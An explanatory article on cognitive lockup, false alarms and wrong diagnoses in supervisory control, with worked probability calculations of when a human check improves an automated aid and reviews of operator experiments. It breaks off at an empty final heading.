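# Cognitive lockup, false diagnoses and the human detection of automation errors

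## What cognitive lockup and false diagnosis are

Cognitive lockup is the tendency of people who supervise automated systems to handle faults one at a time, staying with the current fault even when another is more urgent. The term comes from research on operators of process plants, ships and aircraft. SKYbrary's *Cognitive Lockup* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, illustrates it with Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed in 1972 while its crew worked on a suspected landing-gear fault.

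A false diagnosis is a report from an automated system that misstates what is wrong. The system may report a fault where there is none, or it may report a real fault but give the wrong cause, and these two errors call for different responses. Lockup and false diagnosis are connected because whoever receives such a report must decide how long to spend on it, and the longer they spend, the less attention they can give to the rest of the plant.

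### An operator and four subsystems

Both problems arise in supervisory control, where a person monitors an automated process and steps in when something goes wrong. Kerstholt and Passenier, in *Fault management in supervisory control* (2000), describe the operator's main task as monitoring whether the system stays within set ranges and intervening only in unusual situations. They note that this arrangement reduces situation awareness, the operator's up-to-date knowledge of the system's state. The job is quiet for long stretches and then suddenly difficult. Bainbridge (1983) observed that when a person has to take over by hand, something is probably already wrong with the process, so controlling it takes unusual actions. She argued that the operator at that moment needs more skill and a lighter load than average, but a fault makes the load heavier.

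An operator in a ship's control room might be responsible for four subsystems: propulsion, electricity, cooling water and fuel. Each has a display of raw readings (temperatures, pressures, flows), and the operator can open only one display at a time. An alarm sounds because the cooling water is too hot. A diagnostic aid, a program that compares symptoms with known faults, shows beside the alarm that the cause is a failed cooling pump.

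The alarm and the message about the pump are different kinds of information. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes the simplest alarm system as binary. It stays silent while a measured value remains within its target range and sounds when the value leaves that range. Such an alarm indicates only that something is abnormal. The message about the pump is an automated diagnosis, a statement of which fault has caused the symptoms. An operator can, and sometimes should, accept the alarm but reject the diagnosis.

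While the operator attends to the cooling water, nobody is watching the other three subsystems. The subsystems also depend on one another. Hot cooling water will eventually stop the engine, and a loss of electricity will stop the pump, so a single fault can set off alarms in several places in quick succession.

### False alarms, missed faults and wrong diagnoses

No alarm system is perfectly reliable, which Manzey and colleagues attribute to technical limits and noisy data. Designers usually prioritize keeping missed faults low and accept more false alarms in exchange.

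A false alarm is a report of a fault when there is none. On the ship, the cooling water is at its normal temperature, but a drifting sensor has triggered the alarm. The operator has to find out quickly that nothing is wrong and go back to watching everything else. A second thermometer on the same pipe might confirm in seconds that the temperature is normal. But a search for a fault that does not exist has no natural end, because an operator who finds one normal reading can always check another.

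A missed fault is a real fault that the system does not report. For example, fuel may be leaking slowly without triggering an alarm because the fuel pressure is still just above its limit. The operator will discover the leak only by opening the fuel display unprompted. To find missed faults, operators therefore need to scan all four subsystems regularly, but working on an alarm interrupts this scanning.

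In a wrong diagnosis, the fault is real but the system gives the wrong cause. For example, the system may report a failed pump when the water is too hot because weed has blocked the pump's sea water inlet. The operator has to believe the alarm but doubt the explanation, which takes some knowledge of how the subsystem works. A failed pump and a blocked inlet both reduce the flow and raise the temperature, but the operator can distinguish them by the pump's speed, because a failed pump has stopped and a pump behind a blocked inlet is still turning. An operator who does not check the speed will start the spare pump, which draws through the same blocked inlet, and will lose several minutes finding out that the water is no cooler.

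Looking at the pump's speed before acting is a cross-check, which means comparing the diagnosis with other information. Manzey and colleagues point out that when a cross-check is possible, an operator can act on the alarm, ignore it, or check before deciding. Checking takes time away from other tasks. If there is no independent reading, as with a smoke detector in a remote compartment, the operator must decide whether to act with little information besides the alarm's past record.

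Researchers express that record as the positive predictive value, the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. If seven of the last ten cooling alarms were real, the value is 0.7. The negative predictive value is the share of occasions without an alarm on which there was no fault. Both values depend on how often faults occur as well as on the quality of the sensors.

### Cognitive lockup

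Suppose a second alarm sounds on the ship. The cooling fault will damage the engine in about half an hour. The new alarm warns that oil pressure is falling in the generator, and within five minutes the ship will lose its electricity and steering. The operator should leave the cooling fault and turn to the generator at once. An operator who glances at the generator alarm, decides to finish with the pump first and turns to the generator eight minutes later has shown cognitive lockup.

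Most later work uses the definition of cognitive lockup from Moray and Rotenberg (1989), who studied people supervising a simulated plant with four subsystems. *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*, by Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, words it as "the tendency of operators to deal with disturbances sequentially". Mioch and colleagues infer that lockup does not occur when people have time to do all their tasks in turn. Handling faults one at a time is sensible as long as nothing suffers by waiting. It may even be the best policy when subsystems depend on one another, since repairing a cause also removes its effects. It becomes an error when the fault that has to wait is the more urgent one. In *Cognitive task load analysis*, Neerincx (2003) includes this condition explicitly, describing people as focusing on one task and being reluctant to switch to another, even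 if the other has a higher priority.

Not everyone uses the term this way. A release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), describes lockup as focusing longer on an initial failure than on subsequent ones. This description omits urgency, so it would also cover an operator who took longer over the initial failure only because it was harder. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, a flight-simulator study, uses a stricter measure, the time pilots took to start handling a new, high-priority task. Even on that measure, a long delay may mean that the operator never noticed the generator alarm or that they noticed it and put it off, and a louder alarm would help only in the first case.

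Some writers also use the word for what others call fixation, which is holding on to an early explanation of a fault after the evidence has turned against it. Fixation differs from lockup in that it concerns the explanation the operator believes rather than the fault they choose to work on. An operator can show either without the other, but a wrong diagnosis can easily cause both. For example, while the operator remains convinced that the pump has failed, no repair cools the water, so the cooling fault stays unresolved and the generator goes unattended.

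### Paralysis, freezing and overload

During cognitive lockup, operators stop supervising the system as a whole but stay busy with one problem. An operator might read gauges, start the spare pump and telephone the engine room, but not scan the fuel display or weigh the generator alarm against the cooling alarm.

A person who freezes stops acting. Leach (2005), in *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency*, describes disaster victims who die because they do nothing in the face of danger. He attributes this to the supervisory attentional system, a component of attention that can prepare a response in advance but cannot produce one on the spot. In a sudden emergency, trained people fall back on the response they have practised, while untrained people may act irrationally or fail to act at all. Roelofs (2017), in *Freeze for action*, treats freezing as a defensive reaction that humans share with other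 animals, in which they stay still but attentive, the heart slows, and the muscles stay tense, ready for movement. A frozen operator would respond to neither alarm. Lockup, as Moray and Rotenberg define it, requires no threat or fear, only an absorbing fault.

Overload is more closely related to lockup. Neerincx describes the load on an operator by three quantities: the share of the available time that tasks take up, the number of switches between tasks, and the level of information processing, meaning how far the work requires fresh analysis instead of habit or written procedure. A common rule of thumb is that tasks should fill no more than 70 to 80 percent of the time. Three faults that each need four minutes of work within the next 15 minutes would fill 80 percent. In Neerincx's scheme, overload is a risk when all three quantities are high, while lockup is a risk when the first two are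 high, regardless of the third, so an operator could stay fixed on a routine repair as firmly as on a difficult one.

Overload and lockup differ in behaviour more than this scheme might suggest. According to Schreuder and Mioch's *The effect of time pressure and task completion*, people in overload do not know what to do and switch between tasks too much. An overloaded operator on the ship would start on the pump, turn to the generator, go back to the pump and finish neither. An operator in lockup knows what to do next but switches too little. Unlike Neerincx, Schreuder and Mioch doubt that a high workload causes lockup at all.

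### Automation bias, complacency and the cry-wolf effect

Lockup concerns how an operator divides attention among faults. Three other terms concern how the operator uses the automation, and they are easy to confuse with lockup because any of them can also leave a fault unaddressed.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of weighing all the available information. For example, the operator reads that the pump has failed and starts the spare, although the open display shows the pump turning normally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias in much the same way for users of technology in general, and includes both acting on incorrect advice and overlooking problems that a system fails to flag. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the established names for these two errors. A commission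 error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the operator starts the spare pump. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the operator does nothing about the fuel leak because the fuel alarm is silent.

Complacency means too little checking of automation that has usually worked. After months of correct diagnoses, the operator no longer opens the cooling display before acting on the aid's message. An operator with automation bias, by contrast, may have looked at the display and disregarded the reading. Researchers disagree about whether the two are distinct. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably for simplicity, while acknowledging that some researchers trace them to different causes. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treat them as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention. The difference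 still matters to someone designing a control room, because a reminder to open the display would do little for an operator who already has it open and defers to the aid anyway.

Parasuraman and Manzey also say that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. This makes it similar to lockup. An operator absorbed in the cooling fault checks very little of the automation that runs the other three subsystems, and to an observer this neglect would look just like complacency.

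The cry-wolf effect is the habit of ignoring alarms, or answering them slowly, after many false ones. The cooling alarm has sounded falsely six times this week, so the operator silences the seventh alarm without looking, although the water is hot this time. The habit may also spread to other alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, discusses a conflict warning that is often false and sounds the same as other warnings, which might lead controllers to disregard them all.

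Compliance means acting on an alarm as if the fault were real, and reliance means taking no action while no alarm sounds. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance. An operator who never opens the fuel display because the fuel alarm is silent shows too much reliance, but could also show too little compliance by ignoring the cooling alarm when it sounds.

### Too much checking and too little

These errors call for opposite remedies. Of two operators on sister ships, one might receive the false cooling alarm, find a normal reading on the second thermometer, and then spend ten minutes tracing the sensor's wiring while the generator fails. The other might receive the wrong diagnosis about the pump, accept it within two seconds and start the spare. A standing order to verify every diagnosis thoroughly would have helped the second operator but encouraged the first to keep tracing wires. An order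 to trust the aid and move on would have left the blocked inlet undiscovered.

Romeo and Conti describe relying too much and relying too little on automation as opposite forms of badly calibrated trust, meaning trust that does not match how often the system is right. Lockup does not fit neatly on that scale. An operator may trust the aid completely, accept a correct diagnosis at once, and still spend too long on the fault because the repair is absorbing. So the time an operator spends on a fault needs to be explained separately from their trust in the fault report.

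Meij (2004), in *Sticking to plans*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, asked whether people stay with a fault too long because their capacity is limited or because their decision-making is biased. The two causes call for different remedies. Operators who lack the capacity to take up a second fault need less work or more colleagues, while those who misjudge the value of switching need to see the consequences of delay.

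The other question is when human judgement improves on an unreliable diagnosis. An operator who corrects half of the aid's mistakes will also sometimes overrule it when it is right. Whether checking the aid's diagnoses benefits the ship depends on how often the aid is right and on what happens in the other three subsystems while the operator checks.

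## When a human check should help, by calculation

An operator who checks an automated diagnosis corrects some mistakes and makes others. A few probabilities are enough to calculate by hand whether the operator will correct more mistakes than they make. The calculation starts with the alarm, because the operator has to know whether there is a fault before looking for its cause.

### Rare faults and false alarms

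Suppose the ship's cooling alarm tests the water once an hour, and one test in 1,000 falls during a real cooling fault. The alarm sounds in 99 percent of the tests that fall during a fault and in 1 percent of the others, which makes it a good detector. In 100,000 tests, 100 will fall during a fault, and the alarm will sound in 99 of them. It will also sound in 999 of the 99,900 tests without a fault. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms the operator hears will be real, so the positive predictive value is 9 percent.

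Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same figure directly. Let b be the base rate (the share of tests with a fault), h the share of faults that set off the alarm, and a the share of fault-free tests that set it off. Then

probability of a fault, given an alarm = hb / (hb + a(1 − b))

When b is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator. Raising h from 99 to 100 percent would lift the value only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent, whereas cutting a from 1 to 0.1 percent would lift it to about 50 percent. The usual preference for false alarms over missed faults raises a. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that imminent car collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false, even from a sensitive system. Silence is much more reliable. The ship's alarm stays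 quiet in 98,902 tests and misses a fault in only one of them.

A cross-check can help show whether the poor alarm is right. Before the alarm sounds, the odds of a fault are 1 to 999. The alarm is 99 times as likely to sound with a fault as without one, so it raises the odds to 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10. If a second thermometer, just as accurate and with its own separate errors, also reads hot, the odds rise 99-fold again, and the probability of a fault goes from 9 to 91 percent. But if the second display uses the same sensor as the alarm, it will read hot whether or not there is a fault, and the probability stays at 9 percent.

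### What a check gains and loses

Suppose the fault is real and the aid names the right cause with probability p. The operator rejects a wrong diagnosis with probability d and a right one with probability f. After either rejection, the operator works out the cause afresh and succeeds with probability m.

The check improves the outcome when the aid is wrong, the operator rejects its diagnosis and then finds the true cause, which has probability (1 − p)dm. It worsens the outcome when the aid is right but the operator rejects its diagnosis and settles on something else, which has probability pf(1 − m). In every other case the check makes no difference to accuracy. So

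change in accuracy = (1 − p)dm − pf(1 − m)

The change is zero at the break-even reliability, the accuracy of the aid above which this particular check does more harm than good:

break-even reliability = dm / (dm + f(1 − m))

Suppose an able operator rejects 80 percent of wrong diagnoses (d = 0.8) and 10 percent of right ones (f = 0.1), and finds the true cause after 85 percent of rejections (m = 0.85). An aid that is right 90 percent of the time makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 diagnoses. The operator rejects 80 of them and corrects 68. The operator also rejects 90 of the 900 right diagnoses and fails to return to the right answer in 13 or 14 of those cases. Accuracy rises from 90 to about 95.5 percent.

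The same operator makes a 99 percent aid less accurate. In 1,000 cases, the aid makes only 10 mistakes, of which the operator corrects about 7, and gives 990 right answers, of which the operator spoils about 15. Accuracy falls to about 98.2 percent. This operator's checks lower accuracy whenever the aid alone is more than about 97.8 percent accurate. An operator who improved accuracy when the company bought the aid could therefore reduce it after a software upgrade, with no change in skill.

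The formula is easier to interpret in odds. At break-even, the odds that the aid is right equal (d/f) × m/(1 − m). The ratio d/f is how many times as likely the operator is to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one, here 8. The second factor is the odds that the operator's own diagnosis is right, here about 5.7 to 1. The product is about 45 to 1. If an operator rejects right and wrong diagnoses equally often, d/f is 1 and break-even is m, so the operator helps only if they diagnose more accurately than the aid.

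Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, work through an equation with the same terms. In their example, the aid is right 70 percent of the time and the user, working alone, 60 percent. The user accepts half of the advice at random. Considering it takes time, so the user is right on only 40 percent of the problems where they reject it. Together they get 55 percent right, worse than either alone. If the user accepts 70 percent of the good advice and 30 percent of the bad, they reach 66 percent, which is better than the user alone but worse than always following the aid. In another example, the aid is right only 55 percent of the time, but the user accepts 90 percent of its good advice and 10 percent of its bad, and together they reach 68 percent. An aid can therefore help even when it is less accurate than its user, provided the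 user can tell its good advice from its bad.

Human checkers may rarely be able to tell right outputs from wrong ones this well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted 61 percent of an AI model's wrong suggestions on questions where the model had little confidence. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, their own answer was correct only 28.9 percent of the time.

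### When operator and aid share their evidence

The value of d depends heavily on what the operator looks at. Suppose the pump's speed sensor has failed and reads zero while the pump is turning, so the aid reports a failed pump. A careful operator opens the cooling display, sees a speed of zero, and confirms the diagnosis.

If this operator rejects only 10 percent of wrong diagnoses, with f and m as before, the break-even accuracy for the aid falls from 97.8 to 85 percent, so checking the 90 percent aid now does harm. Per 1,000 diagnoses, the operator corrects 8 or 9 mistakes and spoils 13 or 14 right answers, leaving accuracy at 89.5 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because someone misled by the sensor would also do worse than 85 percent when working out the cause afresh. The operator has followed the procedure and may be more confident than before because the aid and the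 display agree, although both depend on the same sensor reading. Sending someone to listen to the pump would be a better check, since a broken speed sensor cannot affect the sound.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this kind of dependence as excess joint error, the covariance between the human's errors and the machine's. If the aid is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the operator, working alone, is wrong in 15 percent, both will be wrong in 1.5 percent if their errors are independent. If both are wrong in 8 percent, the excess is 6.5 points, and the operator would be right in only two of every ten cases that the aid gets wrong. This excess cannot be calculated from their separate accuracies alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how errors must be related for a pair to outperform both its members, and finds that current models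 do not naturally meet this condition on real forecasting benchmarks.

The same calculation applies when the checker is a machine. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) counted how many wrong answers were corrected and how many correct answers were made wrong when AI models reconsidered 150 competition mathematics questions. Models that only reasoned again seldom changed their answers. When the models instead wrote and ran programs, they corrected more answers than they made wrong at every level of agreement Ma and Zhang required. A program's output is at least a different kind of evidence from further reasoning, but the experiment did not isolate running the code as the cause of the better results.

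A control room can also keep the operator's judgment independent of the aid by having the operator commit to a diagnosis before seeing the aid's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested this method with a second person who settled disagreements between the first person and the AI. It was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten of their datasets, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. A ship with one operator on watch could not supply that second person.

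### Unequal costs and unwatched minutes

So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that correcting a wrong diagnosis does K times as much good as rejecting a right one does harm. The break-even odds are then K times as high. If a wrong diagnosis would ruin the engine, while rejecting a right one would only lead to a needless inspection of the inlet, K might be 10. The break-even point for the able operator then rises to 99.8 percent, so even the 99 percent aid is worth checking. If rejecting a right diagnosis does ten times as much harm as accepting a wrong one, K is 0.1. The break-even point then drops to 82 percent, and the operator should accept the 90 percent aid's diagnoses without checking them.

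Checking also takes time, during which nobody watches the other three subsystems. Suppose an urgent fault has a 1 percent chance of starting elsewhere in any minute, and discovering it late does as much harm as two wrong diagnoses. Each minute of checking then adds an expected harm equal to 0.02 of a wrong diagnosis. For the able operator with the 90 percent aid, the check prevents a net 0.0545 wrong diagnoses on average, so it helps only if it takes less than about two and three-quarter minutes. With a 97 percent aid, still below the original break-even, the limit is about 18 seconds. If every check takes two minutes, break-even reliability falls from 97.8 to about 92 percent.

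Cognitive lockup can therefore make a worthwhile check harmful even if the operator finds the right cause. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only if the likely improvement in the diagnosis outweighs the harm from neglecting the rest of the ship, regardless of how long the operator has already spent or how close to an answer they feel.

### Where the formula is too simple

Using a single m is the simplification that matters most. It assumes that an operator who wrongly rejects "failed pump" will still return to that diagnosis 85 percent of the time. If rejection is final, every right diagnosis that the operator rejects is lost. Break-even then becomes dm/(dm + f), or 87 percent, and the able operator who improved the 90 percent aid by more than five points now reduces its accuracy to about 88 percent. People may also well misdiagnose the same faults that the aid does, which would make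 m lower after a wrong diagnosis than after a right one. Lehner and colleagues expect such a correlation wherever the aid and its user draw on the same knowledge, and therefore doubt that designers should build aids to mimic human experts.

The aid's reliability also varies from fault to fault. An aid might be right on 99 percent of common faults and 50 percent of unusual ones, with one fault in twenty being unusual. Its average would be about 96.6 percent. The able operator would then gain 0.9 of a percentage point by checking everything, but 1.7 points by checking only the unusual faults, which would also save nearly all the checking time. To do this, the operator must recognise that a fault is unusual before knowing what it is, which may be the hardest part of the job. Operators might do so from the symptoms, or from knowing which sensors the aid relies on.

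Finally, d and f vary. Tired operators will have different values from fresh ones, and an operator who has just caught the aid in a mistake may for a while reject more of its diagnoses, both right and wrong.

### The operator and the alarm as two detectors

The break-even formula takes the operator's rejections as given, whereas models based on signal detection theory derive them from the evidence. A detector observes some quantity, such as a temperature, that tends to be higher when there is a fault but overlaps with its normal range. The detector's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages with and without a fault, measured in standard deviations. A detector with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance. If it reports a fault whenever the quantity is above a threshold midway between the averages, a d′ of 1 gives 69 percent correct and a d′ of 3 gives 93 percent. Moving the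 threshold trades missed faults against false alarms without changing the sensitivity.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and its operator as two such detectors in series, with partly correlated noise. The alarm alerts the operator when its input passes a threshold, and the operator then looks at the data and confirms or overrules the alarm. Designers normally choose the threshold that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best for the pair, because the pair's performance also depends on how the operator monitors and how much other work they have. A busy operator gives less attention to each alert when the alarm sounds often. As *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises their result, the pair may outperform the human alone only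 if the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low.

In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated how much a perfectly rational operator could gain from an aid that gives only a yes or a no. The ideal operator uses two thresholds, requiring less evidence of a fault after an alert than after silence. Bayes' rule sets the gap between the thresholds, which widens as the aid becomes more accurate. If the operator and aid each have a d′ of 1, their combined d′ is at most about 1.3. If the aid's d′ is 2, the same operator adds almost nothing, bringing the combined d′ to 2.06 at best. An aid with a d′ of 0.5 raises that operator's d′ only to 1.08.

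These gains are upper limits. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator and the aid have uncorrelated information, and overlap would generally reduce the gains. When their abilities differ greatly, even a modest error in how much the operator trusts the aid eliminates the benefit. An operator who trusts a weak aid too much can do worse than they would alone, and too little trust in a strong aid can make the pair do worse than the aid would by itself.

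If combining the two gains so little, it may be better to give the whole task to one of them. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes choosing between them by comparing expected values. These depend on how often the human and the machine miss faults and raise false alarms, the prior probability of a fault, and how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose a fault is present in one test in 1,000. The human misses 20 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in 0.5 percent of fault-free tests, while the machine misses 1 percent and raises a false alarm in 2 percent. The machine is the better choice if a missed fault is more than about 79 times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise the human is. Faults are so rare that the machine's extra false alarms can outweigh its far better detection rate.

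### How much of the decision is the human's

A company may keep an operator in the loop for reasons besides accuracy, such as having someone to answer for the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of how much such a person contributes, based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If Y is the automation's output and Z is the action that follows, the human share is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains once the output is known. The share is 0 if the operator always does what the automation indicates and 1 if the actions are unrelated to its output.

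The model describes an ideal operator with full knowledge of the aid and doesn't include time. To compare real people with this ideal, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students act as quality inspectors and judge whether items were defective from the length of a rectangle. A red or green light showed the aid's classification. The experimenters controlled the students' sensitivity through the overlap between the lengths of good and defective items, and each student worked with both a weak and a strong aid.

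| Human d′ | Aid d′ | Ideal human share | Actual human share | Best possible joint d′ | Actual joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The students with poor information and a strong aid contributed almost four times what they should have. Their joint sensitivity of 2.0 was below the aid's own 2.3, so they would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. A large human share is therefore not evidence that the human is useful, since an operator who decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 1. A low share is more informative, because an operator with a share near 0 is not exercising control, even if the job formally includes it.

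### Whether people use aids this well

People mostly do worse than an ideal operator would, and often worse than much simpler strategies would. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people images of random orange and blue dots and asked which colour was dominant. An aid that was right 93 percent of the time gave its answer beforehand, and participants knew how reliable it was. In three experiments with about 40 people each, the aid raised accuracy from roughly 84 percent to roughly 90, which is still below the 93 percent they could have reached by always agreeing with it.

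Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions. Participants did far worse than the ideal two-threshold operator. They also did worse than a rule under which the more accurate party always decides, although in the third experiment that difference was just short of reliable. They did better than they would have by tossing a coin whenever they and the aid disagreed. The closest match was a model in which people defer to the aid at random, with a probability equal to its reliability, which was 93 percent. But participants probably weren't doing that, because their answers shifted towards the aid's much less than the model predicts. Neither telling them how strong the aid's evidence was on each trial nor awarding points for correct answers made a detectable difference.

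The participants were novices in a 45-minute session with nothing else to watch, so the shortfall may be a different size in a control room. Still, *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) report the same inefficiency in tasks without coloured dots. In the face matching task, joint performance came closest to the least efficient models tested.

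People still use automated aids suboptimally when the aids are more reliable. In Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids with reliabilities of 85 and 96 percent both improved people's discrimination. But *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty in an experiment with 127 participants, and found that people fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not increase their dependence on the aid enough as it improved or as their own judgement became less useful. In the break-even formula, this means f stays too high as p rises.

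## Experiments on operators facing several faults at once

People who judged coloured dots or matched faces had one decision to make and nothing else to watch, but lockup can appear only when a second fault arrives while the first is unsolved. Moray and Rotenberg (1989) created that situation in a simulated thermal-hydraulic plant, which moves heat by pumping fluid through four subsystems. In one scenario a single subsystem developed a fault, and in another a second fault began in a different subsystem before participants could have finished with the first. Moray and Rotenberg recorded eye movements as well as control actions, because a person may look at a fault long before doing anything about it. According to Mioch and colleagues, participants turned their attention to the second fault much later than to the first.

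Moray and Rotenberg thought the delay occurred because people can process only so much information at once, and the first fault had used up that capacity. But people with capacity to spare would show the same delay if they preferred to finish what they had started.

In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, Kerstholt, Passenier, Houttuin and Schuffel (1996) had participants supervise four subsystems of a simulated ship and correct any that deviated from normal. Before correcting a deviation, participants had to find its cause by requesting more information about the subsystem. The experimenters varied how many disturbances occurred at once and how often each subsystem failed. When another fault appeared, participants could stabilise the affected subsystem to gain time for diagnosis. Most did not use this option and worked through the disturbances one after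 another. While diagnosing, they also tended to ignore their other duty, monitoring the ship.

This is better evidence of a problem than the delay in the thermal-hydraulic plant. The four subsystems were independent, so participants had no reason to hope that repairing the first fault would also clear the second. Stabilising a subsystem presumably took much less thought than diagnosing it, so a shortage of mental capacity is a less convincing excuse. However, participants differed widely in strategy and reasoning ability, so lockup was common but not universal.

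### Limited capacity and poor awareness

Neither experiment explained why people stayed with the first fault. Meij used a computer simulation of fires on a ship to try to find out why. Participants clicked on a fire to show they had detected it, then diagnosed how urgent it was and how to treat it. When two fires burned at the same time, participants had to choose between them.

If the first fire causes lockup by using up capacity, a first fire that is harder to diagnose should cause more lockup. Meij made the diagnosis harder, and also varied whether the second fire started during the first diagnosis or after it. According to Mioch and colleagues, the added complexity did not affect how soon participants detected the second fire or the degree of lockup. Perhaps participants had capacity to spare even in the harder version, in which case we can learn little from the experiment about operators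 at their limit. Still, the result rules out the simplest capacity explanation, in which any increase in the difficulty of one fault delays the response to the next.

People can also drop a task very quickly when signalled to. *Strategic Task Management*, from the National Academies Press, reviews experiments in which people stopped an action within 200 to 400 milliseconds of a signal, whether the action was simple or complex, practised or new. Typists stopped within a keystroke or two. When the signal also called for a different response, people who succeeded in stopping the old action could begin the new one without interference from it. But a new alarm does not usually come with an order to abandon the current repair, so the operator has to decide whether the alarm justifies doing so. According to the review, severe stress may also make people insensitive to signals to stop, and most of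 the experiments on rapid switching involved little stress.

Poor situation awareness may also contribute to cognitive lockup. Kerstholt and Passenier suggested that operators are more likely to lock up when automation has left them with little understanding of how the subsystems are connected. Jones and Endsley (1996) traced many flight accidents involving poor situation awareness to a failure to monitor information that was plainly available. Schreuder and Mioch point out that lockup could itself have caused such failures. For example, a pilot absorbed in one problem might stop checking the altimeter and lose track of the altitude.

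Meij's participants detected the second fire but left it burning until they had dealt with the first, so poor awareness cannot be the whole explanation. Poor awareness may matter more on the ship with four subsystems, where participants neglected their monitoring, than in a task where each new fire appears on the screen.

### Workload

Neerincx's account of task load predicts lockup when tasks fill most of the available time and require many switches. Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman (2006) tested the account in *Cognitive task load in a naval ship control centre*, with people handling emergencies on a ship. When all three of Neerincx's measures of load were high, participants became overloaded, and the account predicts that they were also at risk of lockup. But Schreuder and Mioch report that the study found no evidence of lockup, and that these participants switched between tasks much more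 than the best strategy required.

A heavy workload is therefore not enough to produce lockup. It could still contribute at some intermediate level, where people have too much to do but not so much that they completely lose track of it, and *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* links load to lockup among pilots in a flight simulator. People can sometimes still prioritize under a heavy workload. *Strategic Task Management* describes two simulations in which pilots mostly let the less important tasks suffer when workload rose, although they rarely moved those tasks to a quieter period when they could.

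### The cost of switching

Jersild showed in 1927 that people are slower and less accurate when they switch between tasks than when they repeat one. Psychologists disagree about the reason. Pashler (1994) proposed a bottleneck in which the mind can select a response for only one task at a time, so the second task has to wait. Meyer and Kieras (1997) argued that people control the order of the tasks and postpone the second one strategically. If Pashler is right, some delay is unavoidable, whereas on Meyer and Kieras's view training or incentives might remove it.

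These delays are often a fraction of a second, which would hardly matter to an operator with five minutes to save the generator. Control room operators probably lose more time catching up on the state of each subsystem when they switch to it. An operator who leaves the cooling pump halfway through a diagnosis may have to read the pressures again on returning.

Meij suggested that people stay with a task because the drawbacks of switching seem too great to them. When he made it obvious that the benefits of switching outweighed the drawbacks, lockup became considerably less common but did not disappear. Participants left the current fire only when the drawbacks of leaving it were disproportionately small. Meij concluded that they had enough capacity to switch but were biased in deciding whether to.

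People are also generally reluctant to switch tasks outside emergencies. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, combined results from 31 experiments on how people choose between tasks they cannot do at the same time. People stayed with the current task about 60 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 58 to 62 percent). Many of the experiments had told participants to do both tasks equally often and in random order, so those participants should have switched half the time.

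By itself, this preference is too weak to explain a long lockup. In the model that Wickens and colleagues built on these results, an overloaded operator repeatedly decides whether to stay on the current task. The researchers estimate that the shortest realistic interval between decisions is about 0.7 seconds. At that interval, if operators had a 60 percent chance of staying at each decision, fewer than 3 in 100 would still be on the first task after five seconds. Something about the particular task must make people stay longer.

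The difficulty of a task might keep people from leaving it, but the evidence is inconsistent. The 2015 analysis found that people prefer to switch to easier tasks, choosing them about 63 percent of the time, but concluded from research into interruptions that the difficulty of the current task doesn't affect whether they leave it. Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2016), in *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, instead described people as less likely to leave harder tasks once they have begun them. Meij's experiments with fires support the 2015 conclusion.

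The urgency of a waiting task affects people's choices less than one might hope. In experiments that Wickens and colleagues cite, people choosing among four tasks favored a conspicuous, easy task over one they rated as more interesting and more important. An operator may therefore attend to a loud, simple alarm about something trivial instead of a faint warning about the generator, even when the operator knows which matters more.

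### A task that is nearly finished

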